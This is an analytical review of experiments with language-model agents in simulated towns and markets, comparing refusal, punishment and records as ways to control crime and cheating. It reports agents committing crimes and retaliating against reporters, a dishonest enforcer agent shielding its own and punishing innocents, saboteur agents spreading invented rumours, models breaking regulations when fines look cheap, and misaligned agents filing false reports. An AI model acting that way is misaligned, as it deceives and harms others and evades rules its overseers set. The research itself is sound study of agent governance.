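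They also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Almost two weeks later, those agents had spent 3 to 4 per cent of the money, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

The length of a run also affected the conclusions. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth was nearly the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96, so a researcher who stopped then would have concluded that rich and poor agents keep their positions. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26 weeks.

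Akkil and colleagues write that their towns' fates were essentially fixed within the first week. This is trivially true of the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns, because everyone there had died by then. The Claude and Gemini towns ran for only 15 days, about as long as Regmi and colleagues' shorter runs, so their peace and disorder might not have lasted either.

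## Enforcing the law in a simulated town

In the town that Akkil and colleagues built, reporting a crime had no effect, so the experiment could not show whether law enforcement would have kept the peace. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues reported four studies, with 79 runs in total, of their rebuilt version of the town. They tried different ways of dealing with the same four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

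A town can control crime through prevention, which makes a forbidden act impossible, or through deterrence, which leaves the act possible but punishes it. A ticket barrier prevents people from travelling without a ticket, while an inspector who issues fines deters them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls prevention "regimentation" and deterrence "enforcement". Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used deterrence when they fined firms that divided a market.

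### Refusing crimes or punishing them

All ten residents ran on the same Grok model, a newer one than in the original town because the original model was no longer available. Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose Grok because the original Grok town had been so violent. Each agent took one turn per game hour, and runs lasted two or three game days. From the second study on, the researchers also rewarded crime. Punching or intimidating someone raised the offender's Influence by 80 points, and Influence determined how much an agent earned for its work.

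The researchers compared four main conditions:

- No enforcement: crimes succeed and have no legal consequences.
- Refusal: the program rejects every attempt to commit one of the four crimes, so the victim comes to no harm.
- Punishment with witnesses: a victim or witness can report a crime. The program upholds a correct report with a fixed probability and then punishes the offender at once. The probabilities come from crime statistics for New South Wales in Australia and range from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation.
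- Punishment with a record: the program looks up the reported crime in a complete record of everybody's actions, so it upholds every correct report.

The researchers truthfully told the agents in their prompts which arrangement was in force. They also pre-registered each study, fixing their predictions, conditions and measures before the main runs began. This makes it harder to pick out a flattering comparison afterwards.

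### No crime, but some deaths

Refusal kept crime at zero in all eight runs of the first two studies. The agents still attempted 124 crimes, and Anchor, the conflict mediator, made 109 of those attempts.

Towns without crime did not always survive. In the first study, which had three runs per condition, an average of five agents survived with refusal and four without enforcement. One of the towns with refusal ended with only three residents. The others had died from lack of energy, some with credits left, much as agents in the original town seem to have done. In the second study, the program recharged any agent that ran out of energy but still had credits. None of the five towns with refusal collapsed, which the researchers defined as having fewer than five survivors.

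A program that rejects every punch will never record one, so the absence of crime is not evidence of how the agents would otherwise behave. Their responses to a refusal are more informative. In some runs, the program allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of these, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching, so a ban on a crime also has to cover its substitutes.

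A program can also block only what it can detect. Agents could still insult, mislead or conspire against one another in ordinary messages, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how often they did. The program would not have blocked the false claims of poverty in the original Claude town.

### More crime with punishment than without

The second study compared all four conditions, with five runs of three game days each. Crime was higher in both conditions with punishment than without enforcement, where the researchers had predicted it would be highest.

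| Condition | All crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine | Reports | Reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment with witnesses | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment with a record | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor accounts for the whole increase. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when the town had punishment, and fewest when it had a record. They may have responded to the announcement in their prompts that the town would punish crime. The punishments can hardly explain the drop, because the program imposed only 17 in one condition and 11 in the other over 15 game days.

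Chance may also have played a large part. Among the runs with a record, one had 123 crimes and another had 2. Five runs that differ this much are not enough to show that punishment increases crime, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not test any of their differences for statistical significance. It is safer to conclude that punishment did not produce the large drop its supporters would hope for.

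Enforcement also had little chance to work because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. The third study therefore let agents report from anywhere, again with five runs per condition but only two game days each. Reports rose to about one for every three crimes. The program upheld 42 per cent of reports when it relied on witnesses and 92 per cent when it relied on a record of crimes. These percentages mostly reflect the researchers' settings. With the record, the program upheld every report that matched a recorded crime, and the remaining 8 per cent were three reports that matched none.

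The settings did not determine the amount of crime. Agents committed 154 crimes in the runs with witnesses and 118 in the runs with a record, and the run with a record had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the difference to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But Anchor's crimes must then have fallen from 126 to 107, which is slightly more than half of the total drop.

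The drop may have come from the wording of the agents' prompt, not from the better evidence or anything else that happened in the town. With a record, the agents read that the town would always prove a reported crime, while with witnesses they read only that it might. The third study also had no town without enforcement. A rough comparison with the second study gives about 12 crimes a day with a record and 13 without any enforcement, so even certain proof may have achieved little.

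### When does crime stop paying?

As with the fine in the coin game, breaking the rule pays when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Here that penalty depends on how often victims or witnesses report crimes and how often their reports succeed:

expected penalty = report rate × chance that a report succeeds × penalty

For intimidation, the gain was 80 points of Influence, and a successful report cost the offender 210. Hyland-Wood and colleagues use a report rate of 0.33, which gives

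with a record: 0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69

with witnesses: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34

Both figures are below 80, so crime paid in both conditions. Dividing the gain by the expected penalty for a crime that somebody is sure to report gives the report rate at which it would stop paying:

with a record: 80 / 210 ≈ 0.38

with witnesses: 80 / (0.486 × 210) ≈ 0.78

With a record, about five more reports per hundred crimes would have been enough, but with witnesses the report rate would have had to more than double. The town could instead have kept the same report rate and raised the penalty to about 240 with a record, or about 500 with witnesses. For an offence that is harder to prove, more reports may not help at all. The program upheld only 30 per cent of correct reports of punching, so even if somebody reported every punch, an offender would lose only 63 points on average from a penalty of 210.

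These figures apply to an agent that weighs gains against losses, which the agents in this town do not seem to have done. Crime was profitable for all ten, but nine seldom committed any. In six pairs of runs, the researchers compared a town where Influence had its usual effects with one where it had none. Removing those effects, and with them the benefit of crime, reduced crime in three pairs and increased it in three. So although a report rate above 38 per cent would have made crime unprofitable, it might not have made it rare.

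### An offender that punishment did not stop

Anchor, which kept its instructions to create conflict, committed 90 per cent of the crimes in the second study and 86 per cent in the third, where it received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. Only eight punishments were not followed by another crime by the same agent, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend.

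In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, which for an agent with that goal is closer to a success than a failure. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that findings about how punishment deters people should not be assumed to apply to language-model agents. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion because it comes mainly from one character on one model, as they partly acknowledge. Running the same town without Anchor's instructions, or with several milder offenders, would be a fairer test of punishment.

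The punishment also left Anchor free to act on its next turn. Prison is meant to deter persistent offenders, but it also gives them fewer opportunities to commit crimes. Expelling Anchor would have both punished it and prevented further offences. The residents could have voted to expel it, but they had little time to organise a vote in such short runs.

Offenders often committed crimes against the agents that had reported them, 61 in the second study and 32 in the third. Reporting therefore poses the same dilemma as costly punishment, which could keep the report rate too low to deter crime.

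Such retaliation may be another result of Anchor's profile rather than a general tendency of language models. In the public goods experiments of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the punishment agents received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment they imposed in the next.

### Why a mediator beat a court

The advantage of prevention does not depend on Anchor or Grok. In Ng and Shen's simulated market of 18 selfish traders, honest agents earned the most with a mediator. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 and gave no agent a preference for conflict. They also tested a court, an automatic regulator and the freedom to change trading partners. The table shows what the average honest agent earned. The researchers added no cheating programs in the first 50 rounds, but by the last 50 there were 16.

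| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Conversation only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

If both traders choose to use the mediator, it exchanges the goods as agreed, which prevents either from keeping the other's goods without giving what they promised. The sanctions let any trader spend 1 point to take 3 from somebody else. In the court, a victim spends 1 point to file a complaint. If the court upholds it, the offender loses 5 points and the victim receives 3. If the court rejects it, the victim loses another 2.

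Ng and Shen attribute the poor results of sanctions to free-riding, and say that fees discouraged traders from going to court. But if nobody had used these powers, the markets that had them should have done about as well as the one with only conversation. They were already far behind it in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived. The agents may have used the powers and destroyed value, or the threat may have discouraged trade. Each arrangement was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

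The regulator also relied on punishment, but it did slightly better than conversation alone. It followed the same steps as the enforced rule against dividing a market, from warnings to fines and suspension, at no cost to the victims. It also spread earnings the most evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07 compared with 0.22 for the mediator. The market therefore supports only the claim that punishment did badly when the participants had to pay for it, not that prevention beats punishment in general. Punishment also worked poorly in the town when reporting required a walk to the police station.

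Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediator's market with saboteurs that were also language-model agents. The most successful version cited real trades and invented selfish motives for them, which made honest traders stop trusting one another. It also made tempting offers and then cheated on them. Earnings fell by 13 per cent, to 1,350. The mediator could not judge rumours, even though it could guarantee trades, and refusal has the same limit in the town. The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because the first and clumsiest saboteurs had seemed to raise earnings by 14 per cent.

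### When harsher penalties work

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, found a much stronger response to punishment. They gave 10,000 simulated people an age, income, education and other characteristics that matched national statistics, and had every person make one decision in each of three situations. In one, a person who craves luxury sees a handbag they cannot afford, and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. The other two involved a fight in a bar and an offer of money for sex.

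The prompt gave one of six levels of punishment for the illegal choice, from none to more than seven years in prison. In the main example, which used Qwen2.5-72B, crime fell as the punishment became harsher. At the fourth level (one to two years in prison for theft) and above, no agent in the sample chose the crime in any of the three situations.

The results differ from the town's partly because the threatened punishment was larger relative to the gain from the crime. A year in prison far outweighs the value of a handbag, while intimidation in the town was profitable on average even after the expected penalty. Wang and colleagues' descriptions of punishment also emphasized severity and gave no exact chance of getting caught, so a model could treat prison as nearly certain. In the town, two thirds of crimes went unreported.

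The models also had different tasks. Wang and colleagues asked their model to predict what a person with a given background would do, rather than pursue a goal of its own. Its answers may therefore reflect what it has learned about people and the law. Even as a prediction, zero is too low, since people do attack one another in bars in countries where they can go to prison for it.

Finally, no one was punished in *Law in Silico*'s one-off decisions, so the experiment measured the effect of a threat. The threat may have worked in the town too, because the nine agents other than Anchor committed fewer crimes when their prompts announced punishment. The results contradict each other most clearly for Anchor, whose instructions made conflict a goal in itself.

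Okamoto, Erol and Erol found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) that a weak threat can lead to less compliance than no threat. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant, which had to keep costs down. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. When the prompt mentioned an environmental regulation but no penalty, Grok 4.1 Fast, the model behind the original Grok town, chose a certified supplier 60 per cent of the time. When the prompt also mentioned a $2,400 fine and said an audit was unlikely, that fell to 8 per cent. Half of the models reacted this way.

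The fine equalled the saving and was unlikely, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Mentioning the fine seems to have led the agents to weigh the cost of breaking the rule instead of simply obeying it. Economists have observed the same effect in people. When day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent, perhaps because it made the penalty seem more likely or the rule more serious.

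These assistants served a company's interests, not their own, and each percentage rests on at most 25 answers. Still, the experiment suggests how studies of punishment can disagree without any of them being wrong. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a direct order to use certified suppliers. It obeyed only 34 per cent of the time when the order came with the small fine, but always obeyed when the fine was large and likely. A researcher who tested only one of these fines could conclude that penalties deter rule-breaking or that they encourage it, depending on the fine.

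### Honest and dishonest enforcers

So far, the enforcer has always been a program that applied the rules honestly. In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and made one of them, Anchor's, the town's central enforcer, which refused crimes and judged reports. They compared this with a town where every organisation checked what the others' agents did. They ran each condition five times.

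| Enforcement | Crimes | Punishments of innocent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Central enforcer, honest | 0 | 0 |
| Central enforcer, dishonest | 71 | 55 |
| Every organisation checks, all honest | 0 | 0 |
| Every organisation checks, one dishonest | 0 | 0 |

The honest central enforcer did as well as the shared system. The dishonest one let its own agents commit crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 false reports against members of the other organisations. Only six agents in each run belonged to those organisations, so some of them must have been wrongly punished more than once. The enforcer's favouritism did not protect its own members well, because Anchor committed all 71 crimes and 39 of them were against agents of its own organisation.

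Under the shared system, an action took effect only if every organisation other than the actor's accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation other than the accused agent's could confirm it. No organisation acting alone could therefore excuse its own agents or convict another's. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that these results followed from the design, so they confirm that the rules worked as intended against one particular cheat.

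Two of the three organisations could still conspire to convict an innocent agent of the third, because they would be its only judges. Each organisation could also block the others' lawful actions by refusing to accept them. The dishonest organisation in the experiment never tried this, and the agents had no means of attacking the system itself.

The choice of tests matters because two of the three researchers designed the record system and all three designed the rules that run on it. Pre-registration and published data protect against selective reporting, but not against choosing to test dangers that the system was built to handle. The researchers acknowledge that simpler tools, including an ordinary central log, could have produced the results of their first three studies, so the case for their system depends on the fourth.

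The design left open how the agents would respond to injustice. The researchers expected victims to stop reporting crimes or to strike back, but the victims did neither. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded, and nobody proposed expelling a member of the dishonest organisation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that agents cannot be relied on to notice a dishonest enforcer. However, the agents' prompt still included the claim that the record would prove any crime they reported, which gave them a reason to keep trying.

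Simulated workers in another *Law in Silico* experiment did respond to a corrupt court. Wang and colleagues put a company and three workers in an isolated town, where the company tried to raise its profit by cutting wages and spending on safety. When the researchers randomly reversed 70 per cent of the rulings and new laws that favoured workers, the workers filed 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7, and the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. The workers also turned to protest and sabotage. Each condition had only six runs. The experiment used DeepSeek, so the contrast with the Grok town could come from the model as well as from the false assurance in the Grok agents' prompts.

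An honest enforcer can still receive false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another in simulated markets and a fishery, and removed every reported agent. Half the agents in each group were prone to breaking rules. In two of the three settings, those made this way by training on unrelated bad advice and insecure code also filed many false reports against competitors, and innocent agents were removed almost as fast as guilty ones.

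Checking reports before acting on them helped. Removing anyone who filed a false report sometimes helped more, but it also punished honest agents for mistakes. The most dependable method was to keep a record of each agent's past reports and give less weight to reports from agents that had often been wrong. Each further false report counted more heavily against the agent than the last.
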